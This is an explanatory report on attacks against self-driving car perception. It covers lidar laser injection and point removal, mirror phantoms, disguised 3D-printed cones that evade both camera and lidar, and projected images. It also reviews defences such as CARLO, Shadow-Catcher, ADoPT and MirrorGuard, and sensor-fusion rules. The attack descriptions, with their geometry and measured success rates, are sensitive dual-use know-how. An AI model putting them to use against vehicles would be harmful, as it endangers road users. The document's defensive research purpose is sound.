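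Phil Koopman, a critic of Waymo's approach to safety, asks why anyone should expect the next quick fix to work after "three conspicuous quick-fix failures". In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he also doubts that a company can track every real-world hazard as it arises. This is a fair objection to relying on advance information about closures, because a road crew can close a lane that isn't on anyone's list. He also asks whether Waymo's move towards end-to-end learning has made its fixes harder to get right. If so, that could help explain the "and/or", because engineers who train recognition and planning together may find it difficult to say which of the two failed.

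On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The DMV has given no timeline for its review, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

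## Checking whether lidar returns come from a real object

A car can safely ignore a phantom, unlike a cone, once it has good evidence that nothing is there. Lidar data can often provide that evidence, because a solid object stops every beam that hits it, and false points tend to violate that rule or another rule of geometry.

### How lidar records something that isn't there

A lidar calculates distance by multiplying an echo's delay by the speed of light and dividing by two, because the light travels out and back. If an echo arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the lidar records a point 30 m away in the direction it fired. The point is correct only if the echo comes from the lidar's own pulse and the pulse went straight there and back.

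In a laser-injection attack, the attacker shines laser pulses into the sensor, which records them as echoes at distances that depend on when they arrive. If the false points have roughly the right shape, the detector may report a car or a wall, and the vehicle may stop needlessly. An attacker can also use a laser to swamp a real object's echoes, so the detector may miss the object.

A mirror needs no foreign light, because it bends the path of the sensor's own pulse. Let a be the distance from the sensor to the mirror, and b the distance from the mirror to whatever the reflected beam hits. The pulse travels a + b on the way out and the same on the way back. Half of the total, 2(a + b), is:

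measured distance = a + b

When a lidar pulse travels a distance *a* to a mirror and then a distance *b* to an object, the sensor records a point in the mirror's direction at a distance of *a* + *b*, which is *b* behind the mirror.

For example, suppose a mirror 6 m straight ahead reflects the beam at a right angle to the left, where it hits a parked car 4 m from the mirror. The sensor records a point 10 m straight ahead, 4 m behind the mirror, but the parked car is actually about 7.2 m away, ahead and to the left.

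A flat mirror reflects every beam in the same way, so the phantom has the shape of the real object, but reversed. The phantom's position depends only on the mirror and the object, so the phantom of a parked car stays fixed on the road as the robotaxi approaches. Checking whether an obstacle stays in place can reveal a misaligned sensor, but it won't reveal a mirror.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested mirror attacks against a car running Autoware at a closed campus site. With the smallest mirror area, 0.18 m², the detector reported an unknown object. It reported a car with about 65% confidence at 0.36 m² and 74% at 0.60 m². When Autoware drove the car at 8 km/h with the largest mirrors, the planner ordered a stop in every attack the researchers counted as successful. In separate tests with a stationary car, a mirror in front of a traffic cone made the cone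 disappear from the point cloud.

### Testing injected points against geometry

The best-known checks are meant to detect laser injection. Early attacks of this kind could add very few points. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes one that could add at most ten.

A few points can be enough to make a detector draw a box round a car that isn't there, but most of the beams aimed at that box will pass through it and return from whatever is beyond. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) introduced CARLO, a defence that checks for this in two ways. Its laser penetration test looks for returns from behind the box. Its free-space test divides the space in the box's direction into cells and calculates what share of them the beams crossed without hitting anything. If 400 beams point at a supposed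 car and 340 of them return from the building behind it, then 85% of the beams passed through the box, which could not happen if it contained a solid car.

CARLO relies on real objects being opaque and on injected points being sparse. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that, in a reproduction, CARLO stopped simple injection attacks only when the phantom was near the front of the car. Phantoms are most dangerous there, but as Zhang and colleagues argued, a more distant phantom vehicle can also cause braking.

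The problem is worse when an attacker removes points from real objects. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), CARLO caused more real objects to be missed than the detector missed on its own. A real pedestrian who has lost most of her lidar returns looks much like a sparse fake, so CARLO can classify the remaining points as an attack and delete them. An attacker who knows this can hide a real object without removing all of its points.

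*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) describes a system that checks the space behind each detected object. A solid object blocks the lidar from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves an empty region, or shadow, in the point cloud. Shadow-Catcher traces rays from the sensor past the object's edges to predict where the shadow should be, then checks whether that region is empty. If it isn't, a trained classifier decides whether the object is a phantom or a real object whose shadow an attacker has filled with false points.

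The test depends on clean shadows, which are uncommon on streets. If a lidar is 2.2 m above the road and an object 10 m away is 1.5 m tall, the ray that just clears the object's top reaches the ground about 31 m from the sensor, so the shadow is about 21 m long. A van or a tree in that stretch may stick up above the shadow and return points. Shadow-Catcher flattens the scene into an overhead map, where those points appear to lie inside the shadow. In the same 2021 reproduction, noisy shadows limited Shadow-Catcher's ability to stop even simple injection attacks.

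Shadows can also reveal objects that the detector missed. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) search for empty regions with no detected object in front of them, then locate whatever caused them. They report high accuracy in matching shadows to objects. Misreading a shadow is also less dangerous here than in Shadow-Catcher, because it adds an obstacle, rather than potentially removing one.

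Both CARLO and Shadow-Catcher examine one scan at a time. ADoPT, a defence from *ADoPT* (2023), compares successive scans point by point. A real object was somewhere nearby a tenth of a second ago, and its points move together, so ADoPT flags objects whose points don't follow from the previous scan. In its own tests, it had fewer false alarms and caught more attacks than earlier methods, but those tests focused on phantoms injected into a single scan. An attacker who can hold a phantom steady over many scans would leave far fewer inconsistencies for ADoPT to detect, though *ADoPT* suggests that deleting each false point as soon as it appears would keep a longer attack from building up a history of points across scans.

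Checking the raw light signal, before the sensor turns it into points, could reveal more, but Nagata, Koide and colleagues point out in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) that most commercial lidars don't output it. Their experiments study a different harm, in which injected points distort the car's estimate of where it is. Checks like CARLO and ADoPT protect object detection but not this estimate. Nagata and colleagues compare the estimate with readings from inertial sensors, which measure the car's motion without observing its surroundings, and report detecting the errors with over 90% accuracy.

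### Randomised timing and pulse fingerprints

Newer lidars make injection harder at the sensor itself by randomising when they fire. To place false points where he wants them, an attacker has to know when the lidar will fire in each direction. Older sensors fire in a fixed pattern, so he can synchronise with it. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, say that randomised timing makes synchronisation "virtually impossible".

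Pulse fingerprinting lets a sensor distinguish its own light from other sources. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but Sato and colleagues measured two production sensors that send a pair of pulses for each distance reading and vary the gap between them. The sensor rejects echoes with the wrong gap, though a flood of pulses from another source will sometimes match by chance. A longer sequence of pulses would be harder to match, but it would raise the laser's output, which has to stay safe for human eyes, and could shorten its range. Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, so protection against attackers is a side benefit.

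Sato and colleagues tested injection and removal attacks on a private road, using equipment that could aim at a moving car from 110 m away. The results varied considerably by sensor.

| | Older sensor with a fixed firing pattern | Newer sensor | Newer sensor with pulse fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding objects | About 1,000 false points at 60 km/h; a self-driving test car stopped for a ghost wall | No test; random timing should prevent it | No test; fingerprinting should make it much harder |
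| Removing objects | A self-driving test car hit a mock car | At least 96% success at 60 km/h until the car was 20 m from a pedestrian | At 60 km/h, 100% success beyond 40 m and 50% at 20 to 30 m |

A person drove the car in the 60 km/h tests, which measured only the output of the lidar and the detector. Autoware drove the car in separate tests at much lower speeds. At up to 15 km/h, the car stopped in front of the ghost wall and stayed there until the attack ended. At up to 5 km/h, the car drove into an inflatable mock car during the attack, although it had stopped 7 m short without one. Both low-speed tests used the older sensor. The 110 m figure should also be read with caution, because the researchers began measuring success when the car was 70 m from the pedestrian.

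The removal result for the newer sensor without fingerprinting is strong. At 20 to 30 m, its detector found the pedestrian every time without an attack and almost never with one. A car braking from 60 km/h needs roughly 20 m to stop, not counting reaction time. The 50% for the fingerprinting sensor is harder to interpret, because its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that range even without an attack.

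Newer sensors largely resist the attack that causes false stops, but the removal attack, which causes missed obstacles, still works on some of them. Sato and colleagues think a car could at least detect a removal attack by the distinctive random scatter of points it leaves, and slow down. The scatter would show that the lidar is unreliable in that direction, but not what is there.

### Why mirror phantoms pass these tests

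A mirror phantom consists of the sensor's own pulses, so it has the right fingerprint, and randomizing the pulse timing doesn't expose it. It also passes the geometric checks. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (*MirrorGuard*, 2026) rebuilt those checks from their published definitions, with a few substitutions, and ran them on 191 phantoms from Yahia and colleagues' recordings.

CARLO's laser test flagged none of the 191 phantoms with a tight box around the phantom and two with a car-sized box. The test misses these phantoms because a beam that hits the mirror can't continue to the scene behind it, so the phantom looks opaque. ADoPT's test also flagged none, as expected, because a mirror image moves as smoothly as the object it copies. At one setting, Shadow-Catcher's test flagged 68.1% of the phantoms, but it also flagged 100% of comparable genuine vehicles in simulation because the region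 behind them wasn't empty in those scans.

In the recordings by Yahia and colleagues, phantom points from mirrors are dim, although they had suggested that a mirror return might be "too perfect" and that software could flag it as unusually strong. A randomly chosen phantom point is brighter than another randomly chosen point only about 13% of the time. Brightness therefore helps identify phantoms, but darkness alone isn't enough, because asphalt and shadowed surfaces are dark too.

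### How MirrorGuard recognises a reflection

MirrorGuard is a program that deletes mirror phantoms from the point cloud before any other software uses it. Three of its five authors also worked on the 2025 attack study. Deleting the points is necessary because a phantom can stop the car even when the detector doesn't label it. Autoware's default detector labeled the phantom a car in only 13 of the 216 real scans that contain one, but in the recordings with the largest mirror, clustering turned the phantom's points into an obstacle that overlapped the car's path in 41 of 85 scans.

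The filter uses three physical constraints on any point that a flat mirror produces.

**Aperture.** The line from the sensor to a phantom point has to pass through the mirror. Measure positions from the sensor, and let m₀ be the centre of the mirror, n the direction perpendicular to its surface and p the recorded point. The line crosses the mirror's plane at this fraction of the way to the point:

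λ = (m₀ · n) / (p · n)

A point can be a phantom only if λ is between 0 and 1, which puts the mirror in front of the point, and the crossing falls within the mirror's edges. In the earlier example, the mirror is at 6 m and the phantom is at 10 m, so λ is 0.6.

Mirrors are opaque, so a lidar beam cannot pass through one and return from an object behind it. If the straight line from the lidar to a point crosses a mirror, the point must be a reflection. This check works only if the software has found the mirror's edges accurately, because a beam that passes just outside them can return from a real object.

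**Darkness.** The pulse hits the mirror on the way out and on the way back, and loses some light each time. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, ρ² survives, so a mirror that reflects 80% leaves 64%. The phantoms in the real recordings were much darker, at 14% to 17% of the brightness of their surroundings. The mirrors reflected well, so most of the darkness probably came from the reflected object and the angle at which the beam hit it. Darkness is the least dependable of the three constraints because an attacker can choose what the mirror reflects.

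MirrorGuard first removes the ground and groups the remaining points into clusters. It then looks for large, flat, nearly vertical surfaces that are bright for their distance, and flags anything that appears behind one as a possible phantom. It tracks each possible phantom over several scans, usually at least four, before confirming it. Finally, it adds neighbouring dark points to the confirmed cluster and deletes the whole cluster. During these checks, it holds back only the returns from suspicious directions and passes on the rest immediately.

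None of this involves training. The designers fixed almost all the settings in advance, and the program sets two thresholds from about the first six seconds of one drive with each sensor. But the settings aren't entirely independent of the attack, because the designers based the limits for one of MirrorGuard's secondary alarms on the 2025 study. Without that alarm and another for sparse phantoms, it removes 94.1% of the phantom returns in the real recordings instead of 96.3%.

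MirrorGuard has to combine the constraints to delete returns accurately. With the aperture test alone, about 60% of its deletions from the real recordings would have been correct. Adding the opacity constraint raises that share to about 91%, and the full program reaches 98%.

### Real recordings and simulated drives

The real data come from nine recordings, one for each combination of three mirror angles and three mirror sizes. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the returns that made up the phantom (its recall), and 98.30% of everything it removed was a reflection (its precision). It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other returns, or about 1 in 47,000. Most of the 22.9 million were nowhere near the mirror, so the error rate behind the suspected mirrors may be a fairer measure. There, it wrongly removed 48 of 33,906 returns, or 0.14%. Filtering reduced the number of scans in which the phantom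 obstacle overlapped the car's path from 41 to one.

After filtering, Autoware's detector missed only 21 (0.6%) of the 3,296 real objects it had found in the unfiltered scans. But each miss could leave a real obstacle undetected, so these misses deserve as much attention as the phantoms.

Bouferroum and colleagues ran the driving test in CARLA, a driving simulator, with Autoware controlling a car as it turned past a mirror. They used two of the three mirror angles. At each angle, the undefended car stopped for the phantom in 10 of 10 runs, and the car with MirrorGuard stopped in none. The car also never stopped in the two control conditions, one with the filter but no mirror and the other with a board that didn't reflect. At the angle where the researchers examined the stop messages, all 88 named the phantom.

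The false stops were short, typically 0.88 seconds and always under two seconds, because the visible part of the phantom shrank as the car approached. The detector's score then dropped below its cut-off, and the tracker discarded the object. In further runs at one angle, a second car followed the first and hit it from behind in all five attacks without MirrorGuard and in none with it. This result depends on the simulated driver's reaction time of 1.75 seconds.

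The ten runs in each condition differed only in when the software started up, so they are closer to one scene repeated ten times than to ten separate pieces of evidence. The ten-out-of-ten result shows that MirrorGuard reliably prevents the stop in that scene, but other junctions could give different results.

### Where MirrorGuard's protection runs out

**Speed and number of scans.** A faster car passes the mirror sooner and records the phantom in fewer scans. In simulation, MirrorGuard removed at least 99.5% of the phantom returns at 20 and 30 km/h. At 35 km/h, it missed the phantom in 2 of 10 drives at the two steeper angles, because the phantom appeared in only three scans. No test came near freeway speed. The phantoms in these drives appeared well to the side of the car's path, so the tests measured whether MirrorGuard deleted the phantom returns but not whether the car would have stopped.

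Waiting for several scans delays the detection of real obstacles, which matters even at low speed. Returns from suspicious directions reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the others. A car at 30 km/h travels 6.1 m in 0.73 seconds. If a real pedestrian stepped out in one of those directions, the car would detect her 0.6 seconds later than it otherwise would. The delay affects only about 5% of a typical scan, but that part lies around the suspected mirror, which may be right beside the turn the car is about to make.

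**Brighter phantoms.** Making the simulated phantoms about twice as bright lowered recall from 98.7% to 81.6%. Doubling the brightness of the real phantoms lowered it to 89.3%. Operators who expect bright phantoms can switch off the darkness test. This lowers recall on the real recordings to 89.2% even at normal brightness, but recall then doesn't fall further as phantoms get brighter. The simulated car didn't stop in any of 10 drives with double brightness, or in any of 10 with the darkness test off and a phantom about 3.6 times as bright as normal. A filter can therefore prevent a false stop even when it leaves a fair number of false points behind.

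The real mirrors ranged from 0.18 to 0.60 m², and the simulated ones up to 3.50 m². All were flat and stationary. The design covers mirrors that are large enough to register as a flat surface and bright compared with their surroundings. The phantom must also stay in view for several scans and not appear too far behind the mirror. The design doesn't cover curved or moving mirrors, light that bounces off two reflective surfaces, or mirrors that hide real objects. The tests didn't include rain or fog.

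Ordinary glass may be a bigger problem than unusual mirrors. Lidar beams can pass through a window or the side of a bus shelter and return from a person standing behind it, which breaks the opacity constraint. The pulse crosses the glass twice, so the person would look dimmer than usual. If the glass returned enough light to register as a bright, flat surface, MirrorGuard might delete the person's returns. This is speculation, and Bouferroum and colleagues say a dedicated test of glass façades and wet roads is still to come.

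**An attacker who knows the design.** The researchers also considered an adaptive attacker who, besides brightening the phantom, might place it next to a real object in the hope that MirrorGuard deletes both. In simulation, MirrorGuard then removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's returns and 1.2% of a car's. The researchers also imitated a less visible mirror by deleting 75% of the returns from its surface, which lowered recall to 89%. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the attacks on their own defence and carried them out by altering data, not with new physical set-ups. An attacker who knows the design would also have good reason to look for conditions it doesn't cover.

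**Amount of real data.** The nine recordings contain 2,302 scans, which is less than four minutes of driving. The researchers labelled and scored 224 of the scans, or about 22 seconds. Every recording used the same site and roof-mounted sensor, and the car moved at about 8 km/h.

The evidence from ordinary traffic is just as limited. It comes from two public city recordings with 459 scans in total, less than a minute of driving. MirrorGuard deleted none of the 64,006 object-height returns on the car's path, but it deleted some returns from dark real objects away from the path. Mirror attacks, like decoy cones, are presumably rare, so wrong deletions on ordinary streets matter more than recall on phantoms. A minute of driving is too short to measure the rate of an error that might occur once in a thousand hours.

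### Five learned filters on the same task

Bouferroum and colleagues also trained five published models to find phantom returns. One, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. The others are neural networks, some of them designed for related jobs such as removing noise from bad weather. The researchers trained each model on seven of the nine real recordings, used another to set its cut-off and tested it on the remaining one. They rotated the recordings so that each served as the test, and repeated the training with three random starting points.

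| Filter | Real recordings, all angles in training | Real recordings, simulation-only training | Real recordings, angle outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorGuard (no training) | 96.3 / 98.3 | – | 96.6 / 99.0 |
| LMNet | 98.4 / 97.2 | 3.1 / 2.9 | 50.0 / 97.9 |
| SalsaNext | 88.8 / 99.2 | 56.1 / 0.9 | 60.9 / 91.1 |
| WeatherNet | 70.2 / 62.5 | 0.1 / 1.5 | 23.9 / 43.5 |
| LightGBM | 55.8 / 34.8 | 21.7 / 0.9 | 9.3 / 7.6 |
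| PointNet | 47.8 / 43.8 | 32.1 / 0.7 | 5.5 / 5.4 |

*Each cell gives recall, then precision, in per cent.*

A learned filter can check whether lidar returns come from a real object under familiar conditions. LMNet found slightly more of the phantom than MirrorGuard, with slightly lower precision. It uses eight earlier scans as well as the current one, which may be why it did so well. SalsaNext was less dependable. With the same data, its recall was 98% and 96% from two of the starting points but 73% from the third.

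Models trained only on simulated data failed on real data. All five found at least 96.6% of the phantom returns in simulated drives they hadn't trained on, so tests in the simulator alone would not have revealed the problem. On the real recordings, SalsaNext found 56% of the phantom but deleted more than a hundred genuine returns for each phantom return, so a car using it as a filter would lose real obstacles. The simulator reproduces the geometry of reflection almost exactly and takes its brightness values for the phantom and the mirror from real measurements. The models had therefore probably come to rely on something else that differs between simulated and real scans, but the results don't show what.

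Changing the mirror angle caused a different kind of failure. LMNet and SalsaNext kept their recall on the middle angle when the researchers left it out of training. When the researchers left out the smallest or largest angle, recall on that angle averaged 50% for LMNet and 61% for SalsaNext. Precision stayed above 90%, so the networks mostly failed by leaving phantoms in place, which is safer than removing real objects. They may have learned where phantoms appeared at the training angles, which would help with an angle between those but not with one outside their range.

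The comparison favours MirrorGuard in some ways. Its designers ran the tests, and seven recordings from one site are very little data for training a neural network. Larger and more varied data might close much of the gap. Adversarial training, which adds deceptive examples to the training data, would have to include many more angles and sites. The equation for λ holds at any angle without such examples, although MirrorGuard has been tested at only three angles.

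## Comparing cameras, lidar and radar when they disagree

MirrorGuard and the other lidar checks look for phantoms in lidar data alone. A car that also has cameras and radar can check whether another kind of sensor detects anything in the same place. If an attacker injects laser returns in the shape of a wall, for example, a camera pointing the same way should record ordinary road. But sensors also disagree about real obstacles, and some objects cause errors in both camera and lidar at once.

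### Where fusion keeps a disagreement visible

If someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, the camera records a person but the lidar records flat asphalt. Whether the car's software can act on that conflict depends on when it combines data from the two sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes early, mid-level and late fusion.

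Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw sensor data. For example, the software might give each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel. The projected pedestrian then becomes a patch of points at road height, in the colours of a face and a coat. The combined data contains all the evidence of the trick, but nothing labels it as a conflict between the sensors. Whether the network reports a person depends on what it learned in training.

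In mid-level fusion, a separate network for each sensor turns its data into learned features, which are numbers that describe each part of the scene. The software then merges the features, often on a shared overhead map. An engineer could compare the camera and lidar features just before the merge, though they are hard to interpret. After the merge, there is only one set of features, with no separate record of where the camera and lidar disagreed.

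Late fusion combines each detector's finished list of detections. When one list contains a pedestrian and the other doesn't, an engineer can write a rule for that case and find every instance in the logs. But each detector discards weak evidence before the comparison. If a cone scores 0.3 with both detectors and the cut-off is 0.35, it appears on neither list, even though the two weak scores together might have been convincing.

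Zhou and colleagues note that most recent camera-radar models use mid-level fusion, which lets the sensors share more information but makes conflicts harder to find. A car could combine methods by using learned features to detect objects and separately checking the result against the raw returns.

### Accepting either report or requiring both

The simplest rules for late fusion are to accept an obstacle if either sensor reports it, or to accept it only if both do. As an illustration, suppose a camera system and a lidar system make independent errors, and each misses 2% of real obstacles and reports a phantom at 1% of empty places.

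If the car accepts a report from either sensor, it misses an obstacle only when both sensors miss it, which happens for 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of real obstacles. But it reports a phantom whenever either sensor does, which happens in 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of empty places. If the car requires both reports, it misses 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% of real obstacles and reports phantoms in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of empty places.

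| Rule | Real obstacles missed | Phantoms reported |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 2% | 1% |
| Accept a report from either sensor | 0.04% | 1.99% |
| Require reports from both sensors | 3.96% | 0.01% |
| Require reports from any two of three sensors | 0.12% | 0.03% |

Compared with a single sensor, each two-sensor rule makes one error much rarer but nearly doubles the other, because it has to treat every disagreement the same way. A third sensor can break the tie. With three equally good and independent sensors, requiring any two to report an obstacle makes both errors much rarer. This is a good argument for adding radar if it meets those conditions.

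The choice of rule also determines which attack is easier. If the car responds to an obstacle that either sensor reports, an attacker can cause a false stop by deceiving one sensor but has to deceive both to hide a real obstacle. If the car responds only when both sensors report an obstacle, deceiving one is enough to hide it. A missed obstacle usually does far more harm than a false stop, so designers have good reason to respond to either report and tolerate more phantom obstacles.

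Weighting the sensors by conditions is better than either fixed rule, because a missing report is weak evidence if the sensor would probably have missed a real obstacle anyway. With the error rates above, a lidar report multiplies the odds of a real obstacle by 98 (0.98 divided by 0.01), and a camera reporting nothing divides them by about 50 (0.99 divided by 0.02). Together they roughly double the odds, so an initial chance of 1 in 10,000 that there is an obstacle at that spot becomes about 1 in 5,000.

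Suppose the camera misses 40% of unlit obstacles at night. The lack of a camera detection then divides the odds of a real obstacle by only about 2.5, leaving a chance of about 1 in 250. Under the earlier assumptions, the car should stop when the chance is above 1 in 1,000. If its only choices are to stop or drive on, it should therefore stop for this lidar report at night, even though it should ignore the same report by day.

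For this to work, the software needs an accurate estimate of how well each sensor is performing at that moment and in that direction. An attacker can also exploit the weights. Dazzling the camera makes the car rely more on its lidar, so any false lidar returns the attacker injects have more influence.

All these figures also assume that the sensors fail independently. If both sensors miss the same 0.5% of obstacles, perhaps because those obstacles are small or hidden in thick fog, accepting either report can't reduce misses below 0.5%, which is more than twelve times the 0.04% in the table. An attacker has a reason to look for objects that both sensors miss, or to make one.

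### A cone that both detectors missed

The first research on disguising objects from lidar tested lidar alone. Stickers and paint that fool a camera have little effect on lidar because they barely change how long a pulse takes to return. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) changed an object's shape instead. They 3D-printed the new objects and tested them against Apollo's lidar detector, including from a moving car. The detector missed the object 71% of the time when the attacker knew how the detector worked, according to *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020), but a camera could still have detected the object.

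Two years later, several of the same researchers helped design one shape to deceive both sensors (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*). The team started with a computer model of an ordinary traffic cone. Their program moved points on the cone's surface by a few centimetres, simulated the resulting camera image and lidar returns, and calculated which further changes would make both detectors less likely to report the cone. Denting the surface affects both sensors because it changes where the laser pulses land and how the cone looks in a photograph.

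The attack removed a real cone from the car's list of objects rather than adding a false one. Cao and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the camera and lidar detectors both missed the cone, so no rule for combining the two detectors' lists could have recovered it.

They first inserted the disguised cone digitally into 100 recorded driving scenes in which the detectors always found an ordinary cone. Both detectors missed the disguised cone in all 100. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the result came from the optimisation rather than from denting alone.

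For the physical test, they printed small versions of both cones and placed each at the same 20 randomly chosen positions on a miniature road, in front of a real camera and a real lidar. The system detected the ordinary cone at 19 positions (95%), and the disguised cone escaped both detectors at 18 (90%).

They then tried the same disguised cone on a second combination of models, which used an older Apollo lidar detector. This combination missed the disguised cone at 17 of the 20 positions (85%), but it detected the ordinary cone at only 16. At those 16 positions, it missed the disguised cone 14 times. Both combinations used the same camera detector, so the test shows that the disguise carried over to a different lidar detector, but not whether it would carry over to a different camera detector.

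With only 20 positions, 18 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 68% to 99%, even if the positions were independent. The positions were also close together, in an area where the system detected the ordinary cone best, and they corresponded to a full-sized cone only about 3 m ahead. Cao and colleagues give a braking distance of 7 m at 25 mph, so a car at that speed would have to detect the cone from farther away than this test measured.

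Cao and colleagues tested the attack's effect on driving only in a simulator, because using a real self-driving car would have been expensive and dangerous. Apollo hit the disguised cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. According to the logs, neither detector found the disguised cone in any frame.

The study used Apollo models from 2021 and earlier, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it settled whether the two sensors' errors can always be treated as independent. If each sensor independently missed 2% of cones, both would miss only one cone in 2,500. Independence may be a fair assumption for accidental errors, but it fails badly for an object designed to cause both errors at once.

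The lidar still recorded points from the disguised cone, but the detector failed to turn them into an object. Comparing the two lists of finished detections would show no disagreement, because both omit the cone, but checking those lists against the raw points would reveal an object on the road that neither includes. Autoware stops for obstacle points even when it can't identify the object, so it might well have stopped for this cone. Nothing in the simulated Apollo car detected it.

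### Disguised cones and learned fusion

Apollo combined finished detections using hand-written rules, and Cao and colleagues left the study of networks that learn how to combine sensors to later work. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested disguised cones on two such networks, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction. Both networks combine current camera images with the current lidar scan and nine or ten earlier scans.

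Cui and colleagues inserted the cones digitally into nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They counted an attack as successful when an ordinary cone scored at least 0.3 and its disguised version scored less. Their adaptation of the 2021 method succeeded 3% of the time on BEVFusion and 73% on DeepInteraction. Their own method, which changes the cone's colours as well as its shape and takes the earlier scans into account, succeeded 81% of the time on BEVFusion and 100% on DeepInteraction.

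The 3% may understate the older method's strength, because the adapted version had to use one shape for every scene. Still, an engineer who tested BEVFusion only against that version would have wrongly concluded that it was nearly immune to disguised cones. As in the 2021 study, the attacker knew the model. Cui and colleagues have not yet tested whether physical versions of their cones work with real sensors.

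They also disguised the cone in one sensor's data at a time and left the other sensor with an ordinary cone. The table gives the cone's average score.

| Data showing the disguised cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Lidar only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both sensors | 0.18 | 0.02 |

DeepInteraction's score fell almost to zero when only the front camera image changed, even though every lidar scan still contained an ordinary cone. BEVFusion depended more on lidar, and its average score fell below 0.3 when only the lidar data changed. In both cases, false data from one sensor could outweigh good evidence of a real obstacle from another. Without anyone choosing this rule, the networks had learned something close to requiring both sensors to report an obstacle, which makes obstacles easier to hide.

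Average accuracy doesn't reveal this serious weakness of learned fusion. Engineers can find it by altering one sensor's data and measuring how much the result changes.

### Images that only the camera detects

A projected image can fool a camera, but lidar and radar detect no obstacle there. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) studied this with driver-assistance systems in *Phantom of the ADAS*. When they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked from 18 to 14 mph. In another test, the car stopped in the middle of the road for a stop sign that appeared for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a screen.

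The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. Nassi and colleagues believe it braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, which treats what the camera detects as real even if no other sensor confirms it. This is a guess about Tesla's software, but a sensible one. Ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres, and radar detects moving objects better than a person standing still, so a car that ignored every pedestrian detected only by its camera would eventually hit one.

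Lidar could provide much better evidence. If a lidar's beams are 0.35° apart vertically, a person 1.7 m tall at a distance of 15 m should return about 18 rows of points, while a projected image of a person returns none above the road. Suppose the lidar misses a real person at that distance only once in 10,000 times. With the camera's error rates from the earlier example, a camera report combined with an empty lidar view would make a real pedestrian about a hundred times less likely than before either sensor reported.

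This comparison should use the raw lidar points rather than a lidar detector's list of objects. The detector can miss a real pedestrian who shows up clearly in the points, and the car would then wrongly count the omission as evidence that the pedestrian was only a picture.

Nassi and colleagues proposed a check that needs only a camera. It combines the outputs of four small networks that assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, it had a true-positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives. That is impressive, but the base rate matters, as it does for decoy cones, because nearly all the pedestrians a car detects are real.

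A flat image can fool a camera without a projector. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes anamorphic pictures, which are distorted to look solid from one viewpoint, and reports that several camera detectors mistook them for real vehicles. It measured a correlation of about 0.97 between the illusions and ordinary images, and attributes the mistakes to the similar patterns both produce inside the detector.

A camera detector that recognises a projected pedestrian is working as designed. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which includes tests with projected lane markings, separates such plausible false features from tiny changes to pixels that exploit a flaw in the model. A better camera detector might recognise the projected pedestrian even more reliably, so a sensor that measures depth is useful.

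Harmless pictures cause the same disagreement. If the side of a bus has a life-size photograph of a person on it, the camera will record a person where the lidar records a flat panel. The car can discount the pictured person but still has to avoid the bus.

### Obstacles that only the lidar detects

Injected laser returns produce the opposite disagreement, in which the lidar detects a wall and the camera detects nothing. A real trailer standing unlit across the road at night can produce the same pair of readings, and so can a real obstacle in front of a low sun if glare washes out that part of the image. A car that had learned to discount anything the camera doesn't detect would stop braking for phantom walls, but it would also drive into the trailer.

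According to Modas and colleagues, bursts of light aimed at a camera can prevent the car from detecting objects for about one to six seconds while the exposure settles. The change in light when a car leaves a tunnel is less severe because the camera can adjust more gradually, but at 65 mph the car covers about 29 m every second.

The software could distinguish some of these cases by looking for positive evidence that the road is empty. If the camera image shows lane markings running through the place where the lidar reports a wall, an opaque wall can't be standing there. In the dark or in strong glare, the camera wouldn't show the markings either, so the check would be inconclusive and the car would have to treat the wall as real. The test for laser beams that pass through a supposed object relies on the same idea.

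A check that lets the camera overrule lidar would have to be very hard to fool, because the lidar report may be correct. If someone painted a picture of the road on a real wall, the camera would show open road, and a car that relied on the camera would hit a wall that its lidar had detected.

Mirrors are a harder case than injected returns because a camera pointing at the mirror also records the reflection, and its detector may report a car in the same direction as the lidar phantom. Yahia and colleagues suggest sensor fusion as a possible defence against mirrors, but a camera mounted close to the lidar may not provide an independent check. A camera elsewhere on the car would record a different reflection, or none. Cao and colleagues likewise suggest using sensors at different positions to make disguised objects harder to design.

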